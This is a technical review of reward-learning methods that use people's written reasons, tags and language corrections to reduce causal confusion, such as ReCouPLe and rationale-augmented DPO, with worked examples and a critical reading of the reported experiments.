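This translation lost some information. Holk and colleagues compared GPT-4's entries with those of a human labeller and found that GPT-4 got the feature right 85.71% of the time, the sentiment 77.14% and the magnitude 80%. These percentages match 30, 27 and 28 correct items out of 35, so the check was probably small. Missing a feature does little harm because the comparison still counts, but inventing one is worse because it highlights something the evaluator didn't mention. Of the features GPT-4 reported, 11.54% were invented. Most errors were still consistent with the robot's general goal, which was part of the prompt.

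Speed caused the most trouble. For another participant who also wrote that the robot moved at a slower pace, GPT-4 returned "speed, negative, high". This entry lowers the reward on the fastest stretch of the clip, where the earlier one raised it on the slowest. Both favour slowness, but the second treats the clip as too fast, when the participant had praised it for being slow. (A third participant liked a clip "because of the fast speed", and all these answers went into the same reward model.)

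In another run, Holk and colleagues used only the reasons about safety. The robot could adjust a repelling force that kept it away from people. The robot trained with these reasons kept the force high, whereas the one trained on comparisons alone gradually reduced it. So the written reasons affected the robot's behavior, and a developer can choose which ones to use.

Holk and colleagues attribute the better results to reduced causal confusion. But they did not add a distractor or test under distribution shift, so the results could equally mean that the evaluators' explanations only made learning faster.

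### Predicting the tags

Nayak and colleagues keep the name of the feature. Their reward model starts with an encoder, a layer that turns the measurements for one step (such as progress, distance to the goal and distance to the nearest obstacle) into 256 numbers. These numbers feed two outputs, called heads. The reward head computes the reward for the step. The reason head averages the numbers over the preferred clip and gives a probability for each tag on the list.

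Suppose the tags are "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness", and the evaluator ticked the first and third. If the reason head gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the tag loss is −log 0.8 − log 0.7 − log 0.6, or about 1.09. The full loss is

total loss = comparison loss + 0.2 × tag loss + 0.001 × penalty for large or jumpy rewards

The last term is a form of regularisation, which needs no extra input from evaluators. A later section discusses regularisation as an alternative to asking for reasons.

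People compared and tagged 350 pairs of clips showing a simulated off-road vehicle driving to a goal around obstacles. Nayak and colleagues used 90% of the pairs for training and the rest for validation. They trained four reward models, with and without each extra term, then froze them and trained policies on the environment's reward plus the learned reward multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2. The environment's reward already rewarded progress and penalised driving close to obstacles, so the learned reward only needed to adjust a sensible policy.

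| Weight of learned reward | Training of the reward model | Obstacle clearance | Path length | Success (%) | Blind rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Comparisons only | 1.82 | 11.44 | 66.7 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | With tags | 1.90 | 11.25 | 73.3 | 65.4 |
| 0.1 | With regularisation | 1.80 | 11.16 | 75.0 | 68.3 |
| 0.1 | With both | 1.99 | 11.29 | 78.3 | 67.2 |
| 0.2 | Comparisons only | 1.78 | 11.72 | 65.0 | 23.1 |
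| 0.2 | With tags | 2.01 | 11.65 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| 0.2 | With regularisation | 2.05 | 12.04 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| 0.2 | With both | 2.18 | 11.20 | 73.3 | 80.0 |

Tags alone raised the success rate at both weights, but regularisation alone raised it more. Adding tags to regularisation raised the success rate by 3.3 points at the lower weight and reduced it by 8.4 points at the higher. The clearest point in favour of tags is obstacle clearance, which was highest at both weights when the two terms were combined.

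The samples are small. The success rates and their reported spreads are consistent with two batches of 30 runs per row. If so, tags would have raised successes from 40 to 44 out of 60 at the lower weight and from 39 to 41 at the higher. Chance easily produces differences of that size. Even the largest gap, 39 successes versus 49, is only about twice its standard error if the runs were independent. A policy with no learned reward succeeded 67.5% of the time in a separate test, so the preference comparisons alone seem to have contributed nothing.

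For the blind ratings, three annotators watched matched pairs of runs without knowing which policy had produced which, and picked one or skipped. The column gives the percentage of choices each policy received. Tags roughly doubled this percentage at the lower weight and nearly tripled it at the higher. They changed the success rate far less, so the annotators evidently saw a difference in how the vehicle drove. But regularisation without tags did at least as well.

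Nayak and colleagues ran these tests on new scenes, but none of the scenes broke a correlation that held in training. They also didn't train a model on shuffled tags, which would have shown whether the content of the tags mattered or whether any second task would have helped as much.

### Why the reward can ignore the reason

A network can predict the right reason and still base its reward on something else. Suppose the encoder produces only two numbers, the size and redness of a box. The reason head uses size to predict the tag "size", and the reward head uses redness. In training every large box is red, so the network predicts every preference and tag correctly. Given a large blue box and a small red one, it tags the large box "size" but gives the small one the higher reward.

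The tag loss can't correct this because it doesn't depend on the reward head's weights. It can only change the encoder, which already represents size.

Training the reason head on tags may not even make the encoder represent size. If the evaluator ticks "size" for every pair, the head can learn to output "size" regardless of its input. If some choices depend on size and others on speed, the head can use redness to tell them apart, because red boxes are large in the tagged clips too. Tag prediction is then subject to the same causal confusion as the reward.

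Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, give a general version of the argument. They study networks in which several tasks share one layer and each has its own output. In the linear case, they prove that if the shared layer has at least as many outputs as there are tasks, there is an optimal solution in which every task has exactly the weights it would have learned alone, so nothing passes between the tasks. A reward and ten tags would meet this condition with only 11 shared outputs, and Nayak's encoder has 256.

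The proof shows that such a solution exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. When there are few comparisons, training on the tags may well move the encoder towards useful features before the reward head has learned a stable reward. Wu and colleagues recommend limiting the size of the shared layer to force some transfer between tasks, though the tasks can interfere with each other if the layer is too small. If the shared layer output only a single number, the reward would have to depend on whatever predicts the tag and couldn't trade one feature against another.

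PREDILECT has the opposite weakness, since its terms act directly on the reward but are no longer labelled with the feature's name. Hwang and colleagues try to keep both the direct effect and the name by using the written reason as a direction inside the reward model's calculation.

### Explanations as a second task for language models

Researchers have tested this kind of training more thoroughly on language tasks, including with misleading cues. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained over 700 models to give either an answer alone or an answer followed by a human-written explanation. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The training data contain cues unrelated to logic, such as the word "sleeping", which is associated with contradictions.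 The hard test questions are a shifted test because relying on such cues gives the wrong answer.

With 1,000 training examples, explanations raised one model's accuracy on the hard questions from 73.8% to 75.9%. Attaching each explanation to the wrong example lowered accuracy to 71.3%, so the content of the explanations mattered. But as the number of examples grew towards 100,000, explanations made most of the models worse on the hard questions. Larger models benefited more than smaller ones in the same family. On a second task, commonsense questions, the benefits were weaker and less consistent.

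This is the most direct evidence on whether learning to predict reasons stops a model from relying on distractors, and it is mixed. Nayak's 350 comparisons are at the end of the range where explanations helped, but Nayak's small network learns from scratch, while Ross and colleagues started from models already trained on a lot of text.

In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained language models on comparisons paired with written reasons. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, and added a term that trains the policy to write the reason for each preference. A language model wrote the reasons used for training. On one dataset, the method needed 3,000 comparisons to match what DPO achieved with 9,000, and it eventually did better, with GPT-4o as the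 judge. A model trained on shuffled reasons won less than 1% of head-to-head comparisons against the one trained on the original reasons, and a model trained on reversed reasons won 10%.

Here the reasons affect behaviour more directly, because the same network and output layer generate both the reasons and the answers. On a second dataset, the preferred answers were longer on average (1,305 characters against 1,124). DPO answers averaged 2,066 characters, and adding reasons cut this to 1,299. Just and colleagues also observe that answers get much shorter when the reasons mention conciseness, so the reasons may have trained the model to favour brevity rather than corrected causal confusion about length.

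### Writing the reason before the verdict

Ross and colleagues' models gave their explanation after the answer, so the answer couldn't depend on it. Some newer reward models write a critique of two answers before giving a verdict, so the verdict can depend on the critique. But training usually checks only the verdict, which a model can get right half the time by guessing.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared such critiques with those of human annotators. Even in strong models, the critique was flawed for many correct verdicts, including 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. This hardly ever happened in mathematics, where a wrong method seldom gives the right answer. The researchers then gave models a bonus during training when the verdict was right and the main points of the critique matched the human one.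 These models chose the better answer more often than models trained on verdicts alone.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from another group at Alibaba, bases the reward on the model's reasons as well as its verdict. It breaks each human explanation into separate points and scores how well the model's reasons match them. The model receives that score if its verdict is right and 0 if it's wrong. If people gave four points and the model lists three, of which the first and third match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. Matches near the top of the list count for more, so the model can't score well by listing trivial reasons ahead of the main one.

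One example asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both picked the answer that people preferred. People had objected that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name, and o3 found both faults. But o3-mini praised the emoji and the label "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length, and its reasons matched none of the four points people made. It could have picked an answer that had the label but broke the limit.

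Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons match human reasons less well. With the combined score, the share of human points that the model found rose from 25% to 37%, and accuracy on two benchmarks averaged 5% higher than with verdicts alone. A language model trained with the improved reward model also did 7% better at creative writing, which is stronger evidence than accuracy. But the model still missed most of the human points, and a model can learn to list the right points while its verdict depends on something else. Researchers could test this directly by editing a point in the critique and checking whether the verdict changes.

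## Using a written reason as a direction inside the reward model

Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, turns the written reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips. It then trains the part of the reward along that direction to account for the preference.

They also tested ReCouPLe by building a correlation into the training comparisons, reversing it in the test, and checking which clip the reward model scored higher. Most of the studies so far did not run this kind of test.

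### Clips and sentences as lists of numbers

ReCouPLe represents every clip and every sentence as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A neural network called the trajectory encoder turns the state and action at each step of a clip into a vector, and the sum of these vectors is the clip's encoding, φ.

Hwang and colleagues encode sentences with T5, an existing language model. T5 turns the task description, such as "pick up larger cube to target sphere", into a vector θ, and the evaluator's reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a vector ψ. Training changes only the trajectory encoder and leaves T5 frozen, so the same reason gives the same vector in every task.

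The reward of a clip is the dot product φ·θ, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. ReCouPLe needs reasons only during training, because this formula does not include them.

### Splitting the reward

The software splits each encoding into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The dot product of each part with θ gives that part's share of the reward, r∥ or r⊥, and the two shares add up to the total.

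Suppose the vectors have only two entries. The evaluator prefers clip A to clip B, the reason is (1, 0) and the task is (1, 1).

| Clip | Encoding | Total reward | Reward along the reason | Rest of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

B has the higher total, 4 to 3, so the model gets this comparison wrong. A scores higher along the reason, 2 to 1, so the mistake comes entirely from the rest of the total. The ordinary comparison loss would be 1.31, and an optimiser could lower it by changing any part of the encodings, including parts unrelated to the reason.

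ReCouPLe's *reason loss* is the same comparison loss computed from r∥ alone. Here A leads by 1 along the reason, so the loss is 0.31. The optimiser can lower it only by increasing that lead.

That isn't enough, because the rest of the reward, r⊥, could still determine which clip has the higher total. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a second loss, in one of two versions. The equality variant, ReCouPLe-EC, penalises the squared difference in r⊥ between the two clips, which is (1 − 3)² = 4 in the example. The penalty is zero when r⊥ is the same for both clips, and any difference in their total reward then comes from the part aligned with the reason.

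The inequality variant, ReCouPLe-IC, is more lenient. Write D∥ for A's lead along the reason and D⊥ for its lead in the rest. The loss is

log(1 + exp(−(D∥ + D⊥))) + log(1 + exp(−(D∥ − D⊥)))

The first term is the ordinary comparison loss. The second is the loss for an imaginary pair made by swapping everything between the clips except the part along the reason. Peng's method swaps unmentioned features in much the same way, but from a list rather than in encodings. In the example D∥ is 1 and D⊥ is −2, so the loss is 1.31 + 0.05 = 1.36.

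For a given D∥, the inequality loss is also lowest when D⊥ is zero, but it rises slowly as D⊥ moves away from zero. Suppose an evaluator gives a firm grip as the reason for preferring A. The grip accounts for 3 points of A's lead, and ending closer to the goal accounts for another 2. The equality penalty is again 4, even though the extra 2 points are legitimate, while the inequality loss rises only from 0.10 to 0.32. The equality variant therefore suits pairs that differ in one relevant way, and the inequality variant suits pairs that differ in several.

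The last term limits the share of the reward that comes from the reason, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥|). It is zero while this share is below a threshold and grows above it. With a threshold of 0.5, the term would be 0.17 for clip A, whose share is 0.67, and zero for clip B, whose share is 0.25. Without this term, the encoder could put the whole reward on the reason's direction and lose other information about the task.

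### Swapping the colours

The main test recreates the example of the large red box and the small blue one with cubes in a simulator. Hwang and colleagues built four tasks in which an arm must pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. A program marked the clip in which the arm handled the larger cube as preferred, and always gave the cube's larger size as the reason. In training, the larger cube was always red in Pick and Pull and always blue in Push and Place, and these colours were swapped in the test.

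They ran the test with two kinds of input. The reward model received either the size, colour and position of each cube as numbers, in random order, or camera images. It trained on 1,000 comparisons per task with the numbers and 500 with the images.

The experiments compared ReCouPLe with three baselines. Two were trained on comparisons without reasons, one with a separate reward model for each task and the other with a single model shared by all the tasks. The third adapted the method of Peng and colleagues to written reasons by adding a second comparison loss on φ·ψ. For any one task and reason, r∥ is φ·ψ times a constant, so if the constant is positive, this added loss differs from ReCouPLe's reason loss only in scale. Unlike this baseline, ReCouPLe also controls the rest of the reward.

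The table shows the percentage of colour-swapped pairs each reward model ranked correctly after training on all four tasks or, in the "separate" rows, on only one.

| Input | Method | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Bare comparisons, separate models | 54.0 | 98.7 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| Numbers | Bare comparisons, shared model | 70.7 | 100 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| Numbers | Adapted Peng method | 70.0 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 91.3 |
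| Numbers | ReCouPLe-EC | 77.3 | 100 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| Numbers | ReCouPLe-IC | 60.0 | 100 | 80.7 | 86.7 |
| Images | Bare comparisons, separate models | 16.7 | 61.0 | 46.0 | 5.3 |
| Images | Bare comparisons, shared model | 53.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 58.7 |
| Images | Adapted Peng method | 80.7 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 83.3 |
| Images | ReCouPLe-EC | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 |
| Images | ReCouPLe-IC | 96.0 | 100 | 99.3 | 98.7 |

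The image results are the clearest evidence so far that reasons can reduce causal confusion in a reward model. A model trained for Pull alone, on comparisons without reasons, got every pair right with the training colours but only 5.3% right after the colour swap. It had learned to score redness, so it nearly always chose the small red cube. Both versions of ReCouPLe got about 98% right after the swap.

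Only part of the improvement came from the reasons, though. Without any reasons, a single model shared between tasks with opposite colours averaged 70.5% accuracy over the four tasks, compared with 32% for separate models. ReCouPLe raised the average to 98.5%.

With numbers as input, the equality variant had only a small advantage, averaging 88% against 86% for bare comparisons with a shared model and 82% for the inequality variant. On Pull, it did worse than all three competitors. Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of 1/150, which would fit 50 test pairs and three training runs. If so, the equality variant got seven fewer answers right out of 150 than the shared model on Pull, and neither that gap nor the small average gain means much.

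The equality variant had a larger advantage when training covered only two tasks. With numbers as input, it ranked 82.0% of the swapped pairs correctly in Pick and 94.0% in Place, compared with 60.0% and 82.0% for the shared model without reasons. With images, it ranked 70.7% correctly in Pick and 98.7% in Push, compared with 16.7% and 67.3% for the shared model.

The inequality variant did worse than the equality variant in all four of these comparisons. *Causally Robust Preference Learning with Reasons*, an earlier workshop paper by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, offers an explanation. In the image experiments, both clips in a pair followed the same sequence of actions and differed only in which cube the arm handled and where the cubes started. The rest of the reward should be equal in such pairs, so a strict penalty does no harm. Pairs from ordinary robot data would seldom match this closely.

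The workshop paper also varied the weight of the term that limits the reason's share. For the inequality variant, increasing the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 raised accuracy in Push from 65.3% to 92.7% and lowered it in Pick from 56.0% to 43.3%. The paper's conclusion that values between 0.2 and 0.4 made no significant difference therefore holds only for the equality variant.

### More comparisons or more reasons

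If reasons only made learning faster, enough bare comparisons should eventually catch up. Hwang and colleagues varied the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000, in the two-task experiment with numbers as input:

| Task, colours swapped | Method | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | Bare comparisons, shared model | 57.3 | 62.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Pick | ReCouPLe-EC | 73.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 91.3 |
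| Place | Bare comparisons, shared model | 66.7 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 76.7 |
| Place | ReCouPLe-EC | 74.7 | 84.7 | 94.0 | 92.0 |

In Pick, 200 comparisons with reasons did better than 2,000 without, and in Place they did about as well. Adding more comparisons without reasons improved results somewhat in Pick, so the paper overstates when it says that they only reinforce the reliance on colour. But ten times as many didn't remove that reliance.

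Most of the comparisons don't need a reason. When only 25% of the 1,000 pairs had one, the equality variant still got 78.3% right in Pick. Hwang and colleagues compare this with 54.0% for a model trained only on Pick comparisons, without reasons. The shared model's 60.0% is a fairer benchmark because that model, like ReCouPLe, learned from two tasks, and the gain over it is still a large 18.3 points. In Place, the equality variant got 94.0% right whether 25% or all of the pairs had reasons.

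In Pick, these 250 reasons and the 750 bare comparisons together did slightly better than 200 pairs that all had reasons and slightly worse than 500, so the bare comparisons contributed little. In Place, the bare comparisons seem to have helped, since 94.0% is well above the 84.7% from 500 pairs that all had reasons. Whether an experimenter with a limited budget should ask for a reason each time may therefore depend on the task.

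Removing the equality penalty lowered average accuracy on swapped colours from 87.2% to 72.6% with two tasks and from 87.8% to 74.5% with four, while accuracy on the training colours stayed at about 98%. Also removing the limit on the reason's share changed the results by at most 1.5 points. The stripped-down version is a rather weak baseline, because it has no loss that trains the rest of the reward, which still counts in the final score. That may be why it did worse than bare comparisons on four tasks.

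### Backgrounds and a new task

The cube test is unusually simple because the reason is constant and there is only one causal feature, so Hwang and colleagues set up another test with camera images. In it, an arm pushes a puck to a goal, either without a wall in the way (Push) or with one (Push-Wall). In Push, the background was blue in the preferred clips and grey in the others, and in Push-Wall the colours were reversed. The preferred clips came from a fairly steady policy and the others from a much more erratic one. The program chose among four reasons for Push and five for Push-Wall according to how much each feature had contributed to the preference, much as the simulated evaluator of Basu and colleagues did.

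| Method | Push, backgrounds swapped | Push-Wall, backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Bare comparisons, separate models | 23.3% | 11.3% |
| Bare comparisons, shared model | 36.7% | 22.7% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 79.3% | 90.0% |

Here the inequality variant did better, as expected when clips differ in several relevant ways and each reason mentions only one. A shared model without reasons still scored well below chance, so opposite patterns in two tasks were not enough by themselves. This test did not include the adapted Peng method, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from controlling the rest of the reward and how much from having reasons at all.

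A test in the same simulator measured transfer to a new task. The reward models trained on Push, Push-Wall and Pick-Place-Wall, with 2,000 comparisons each, and then ranked clips of Pick-Place, which they had never seen. A reason such as "lifts puck cleanly" applies to both Pick-Place-Wall and Pick-Place, so a model that had learned to score it in one task should be able to use it in the other. On 100 pairs, the equality variant got 66.3% right and the inequality variant 62.7%, against 54.7% for bare comparisons and 55.3% for the adapted Peng method. Both variants were modestly better than guessing.

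The workshop paper reports a larger gap for a different division of the tasks. With Push as the new task, the shared model trained on bare comparisons got 32.8% right, and the inequality variant got 78.9%. But the joint training without reasons had evidently gone wrong, because that model also got only 32.7% right on Push-Wall, a task it had trained on, while a model trained on Push-Wall alone got 78.6%. The adapted Peng method, at 69.5%, is therefore a better benchmark.

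The transfer tests show that written reasons can help a reward model generalise. But because the tests included no planted distractor, they don't isolate causal confusion, which is only one of many possible causes of poor generalisation.

### Policies trained on the learned reward

Hwang and colleagues tested whether more accurate rewards led to better behaviour. They used each reward model to score a fixed set of good and bad recordings, then trained policies on the scored recordings using offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy never acts in the world while it learns. They plot success rates averaged over three runs.

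In the colour-swapped cube tasks, policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than those trained with rewards from the shared model or the adapted Peng method, and did better than a policy that imitated the recordings. The gains were most noticeable in Pick and Pull. Both ReCouPLe variants also beat the alternatives in the new task, Pick-Place. Hwang and colleagues report up to a twofold improvement in new tasks.

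Pull is a surprising entry in this list, because with numerical input the equality variant had ranked fewer swapped pairs correctly on that task than its competitors. Accuracy and success were more strongly correlated in the puck tasks, at 0.92. That figure may rest on few data points, since the paper compares four methods on the new task.

Offline training is also a fairly weak test of a reward, because a policy that learns from fixed recordings has much less opportunity to find behaviour that the reward model overrates than the policy behind Tien and colleagues' spinning arm had. The results show that ReCouPLe's rewards separate good recordings from bad ones after a shift, but not that they would still work for a policy that explores for a million steps.

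### What ties "larger" to size

The fourth premise requires the learner to connect a reason to the right part of its input. ReCouPLe fixes the direction that represents "the cube is larger", but the trajectory encoder learns what to record along that direction from the same comparisons that train the rest of the model.

Suppose the only task is Pick and the larger cube is always red. An encoder that records size along the reason's direction and one that records redness there will give every training clip the same encoding. ReCouPLe computes all its losses from the encodings, so the losses are the same for both encoders, and training can't favour size however the losses are weighted. When the colours are swapped, the second encoder will give the small red cube a higher value along the direction for "larger", so the reward model will prefer that cube.

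A second task can break the tie if the same reason appears again with the colours swapped. Let the reason be (1, 0), the task vector for Pick (1, 1) and the task vector for Place (1, −1). An encoder gives a cube a 1 if it has the recorded property and a 0 if not. The table shows how far the larger cube's score exceeds the smaller one's under four encoders.

| What the encoder records | Total lead in Pick, Place | Lead along the reason in Pick, Place | Equality penalty in Pick, Place |
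|---|---|---|---|
| Size, in the first entry | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Redness, in the second entry | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Redness, in the first entry | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Redness in Pick and blueness in Place, in the first entry | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Comparisons without reasons, even from both tasks, rule out only the third encoder. The second still fits them because the two task vectors weight its redness in opposite ways, so it can favour red cubes in Pick and blue ones in Place. This may be why the shared model without reasons did so badly with the blue and grey backgrounds. Adding a reason rules out the second encoder, but ruling out the third as well requires comparisons from both tasks.

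The fourth encoder fits everything. It only has to recognise the task, which is easy because one task has a bin on the table and the other has a target sphere above it. The losses don't rule out such a conditional rule, but networks presumably find it harder to learn than size, and the results with images suggest that they mostly didn't learn it.

All the tests with a planted distractor used at least two tasks with opposite patterns. Hwang and colleagues report no test of ReCouPLe on a single task in the main text or appendices; the single-task rows are all for bare comparisons. So the original example, with one owner, one task and boxes whose size and colour always match, remains untested. If the argument above is right, a reason in this form shouldn't help there except by luck.

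It is also unclear how much the meaning of the sentence mattered. In the cube tests, the reason was identical for every pair, and the task descriptions already mentioned the larger cube. If the program had given "the weather is fine" as the reason each time, ψ would have been a different vector, but the losses would have had the same form, and the table above would come out the same way as long as ψ had a positive dot product with each task description. A run with a meaningless sentence would show whether the meaning mattered, much as shuffled explanations did for the language models of Ross and of Just and their colleagues, but the paper does not include one.

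T5's knowledge of language probably does matter when the wording varies. Hwang and colleagues replaced the single reason with 16 paraphrases per task, including "object is larger", "red cube is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked". For the equality variant, accuracy on swapped colours rose slightly, from 82.0% to 86.7% in Pick and from 94.0% to 96.7% in Place. It hardly changed for the inequality variant. If T5 had given the paraphrases unrelated vectors, the encoder would have had to learn each one separately.

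### The same problem in neuro-symbolic AI

Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules, call this problem *reasoning shortcuts*. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. The car still obeys this rule if its network labels pedestrians as red lights. But an ambulance that uses the same network and may ignore red lights in an emergency will drive at pedestrians. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) adds that people are likely to overlook such errors because they assume that a symbol with a familiar name has the familiar meaning.

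The 2023 paper counts the possible shortcuts. A wrong reading of the concepts is a shortcut if it gives the correct label for every training example. If a picture of a 2 next to a picture of a 3 is labelled only with their sum, 5, six readings fit, from 0 and 5 to 5 and 0. If the label is only their product, 6, four readings fit. If the same reading must give both labels, only 2 and 3 or 3 and 2 remain, and adding an example of two 2s labelled with their sum, 4, leaves only the correct one.

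Marconato and colleagues prove that when tasks share concepts, a reading of those concepts remains possible only if it fits every task. In their experiment with sums and products of handwritten digits, networks trained only on sums had an F1 score of about 0% for recognising the digits, and networks trained only on products scored between 38% and 78%. Networks trained on both scored between 98% and 99.8%.

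This supports the use of recurring reasons in ReCouPLe, provided the phrase refers to the same feature in every task. The cube tests met this condition by design, because "larger" refers to the same feature whenever the objects are cubes on a table. But "it was more careful" might refer to speed when a robot carries coffee and to grip strength when it unpacks eggs. Training the encoder to represent both along one direction could create a new confusion.

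A more direct way to fix the meaning of a concept is to label it. In a dataset of real driving scenes, Marconato and colleagues raised the F1 score for concepts such as obstacles and traffic lights from 39.4% to 60.5% by training on labels for them, though the score for the car's actions fell from 71.4% to 68.2%. For the robot arm, someone could label a few cubes as large or small, but the labels would help only if some of the large cubes were blue. An experimenter who has large blue cubes could put them in the comparisons instead.

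All of ReCouPLe's preferences and reasons came from programs, in simulation, so it is uncertain how well the method would work with people. In the cube tests, every reason was true of the pair it accompanied. In the puck tests, the program drew its reasons at random, with more weight on the features that had contributed most, so it could occasionally name one that hadn't favoured the preferred clip. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. A false reason could do more damage here than a false tag does in Nayak's method, because the equality penalty trains the model to give both clips the same reward for everything the evaluator didn't name. If an evaluator chose the large cube for its size but said that the arm moved more smoothly, ReCouPLe would count size among the things not named and train the model to ignore it in the comparison.

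## Language corrections: saying how a trajectory should change

An evaluator gives a language correction by watching a single trajectory and saying how the next one should differ, such as "Move farther from the stove." A written reason instead explains a choice the evaluator has already made, such as "I chose A because it stayed clear of the stove."

Suppose a stove stands at the right-hand end of a kitchen counter, so moving the arm away from the stove also moves it toward the left edge. The evaluator might want the arm as far from the stove as possible, might think 30 cm is ideal, or might like the left side and not care about the stove. The table shows which of these rewards fit each kind of feedback.

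| Possible reward | Prefers 30 cm to 10 cm | Adds "because it stayed clear of the stove" | Says "farther from the stove" at 10 cm | Says "closer to the stove" at 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More distance is always better | Fits | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| 30 cm is best | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Nearer the left edge is better | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

At 10 cm, the correction is exactly as informative as the comparison and the reason together. At 50 cm, it also separates two rewards that use the same feature in different ways. Ticks and marks couldn't separate such rewards in the Feeding task, and a correction can do so only after the evaluator has seen a trajectory that goes too far.

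A correction doesn't specify how far the robot should go. A person who wants 15 cm and a person who wants a metre will both say "farther" at 10 cm. It also doesn't specify how much the person would give up for the change. Suppose two evaluators each value 20 cm of extra distance at 20 points, but the detour makes the task four seconds longer. An evaluator who deducts 2 points per second would prefer the detour, while one who deducts 10 would not. Both could truthfully ask for more distance, other things being equal. A bare comparison between a quick, close trajectory and a slow, wide one would distinguish them.

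### One space for trajectories and phrases

Before anyone corrects the robot, Yang and colleagues collect pairs of trajectories, A and B, and attach to each pair a phrase that describes how B differs from A. The phrase expresses no preference. If the robot moves faster in B, the phrase can be "move faster", even if everybody would like the robot to slow down.

A neural network encodes each trajectory as a vector φ, and T5, the language model that ReCouPLe also uses, encodes the phrase as a vector ψ of the same length. Training aligns the phrase with the difference between the trajectories:

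alignment loss = −log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose the vectors have two entries, distance from the stove and speed, and "move farther from the stove" is (1, 0). If B differs from A by (0.4, −0.3), the dot product is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51. If B were 0.4 closer to the stove instead, the loss would be 0.91. Two penalties keep trajectory vectors from growing longer than 1 and phrase vectors close to length 1.

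Yang and colleagues first train the trajectory encoder with T5 frozen, then train both together. On new phrases and trajectories, the dot product had the right sign 84.9% of the time for cube lifting and 82.9% for button pushing. With T5 frozen throughout, the figures were 76.3% and 73.4%.

The simplest use of this space is to improve a trajectory directly. The robot searches a stored set for the trajectory whose difference from the current one best matches the phrase, then shows it to the evaluator and asks again. Over 15 rounds with a simulated evaluator, the trajectories got better but didn't reach the best possible reward. The robot doesn't take earlier corrections into account, so it can get stuck in a loop. It might respond to "farther from the stove" with a slower trajectory and to "faster" with one that goes back towards the stove.

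### From a phrase to a reward

Learning a reward avoids this because the reward model is fitted to all the corrections so far. Yang and colleagues add the phrase vector to the vector of the trajectory the evaluator watched. The sum, φ + ψ, represents an imaginary improved trajectory. The reward model then learns from two kinds of comparison, both with the Bradley–Terry model:

- The improved trajectory beats the original.
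- The improved trajectory beats other imaginary ones, made by adding phrases that the evaluator could have used but didn't.

The second kind assumes that people ask for the most valuable improvement. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the two entries, and an evaluator says "farther from the stove" when they could have said "faster", which is (0, 1). Under this assumption, moving farther from the stove would raise the reward at least as much as going faster.

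| Weights (distance, speed) | Loss against the original | Loss against "faster" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| (2, 3) | 0.13 | 1.31 | 1.44 |

The comparison with the original gives no information about speed, so the reward model can learn how to weigh one aim against the other only from the comparison with the unused phrase. In simulations, using both kinds of comparison worked better than using either alone.

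This inference can go wrong when a feature is already at its ideal value. Suppose speed matters more to the evaluator than distance, but the robot is already moving at the ideal speed. The evaluator asks for more distance, and a linear reward model gives distance the greater weight. Yang and colleagues use a neural network, which can in principle learn that the value of more speed depends on the current speed, but only from corrections at several speeds.

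The size of the step is also arbitrary. Because phrase vectors have a length of about 1, "a touch farther" and "much farther" move the trajectory by about the same amount. If the original trajectory's vector is (0.3, 0.5), the imaginary improved trajectory's vector might be (1.3, 0.5), which has a length of 1.39. Training discourages the vectors of real trajectories from exceeding a length of 1, so the reward model may be learning from a trajectory that no robot could carry out.

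### Faster learning in simulation

In both simulated tasks, the reward model predicted the evaluator's preferences better after training on corrections than on the same number of comparisons. The trajectory it ranked highest in the test set also reached the maximum true reward after fewer corrections than comparisons, especially in button-pushing.

These results mostly concern efficiency, because enough bare comparisons should also separate the features when the data is this varied. The trajectories came from policies trained on randomly weighted rewards, so height, speed and distance varied in many combinations. The preparation stage relied on the same variety and on phrases that a program had attached using the true features. This stage taught the encoder what "closer to the cube" refers to before any evaluator said it, whereas ReCouPLe depends on the comparisons for this.

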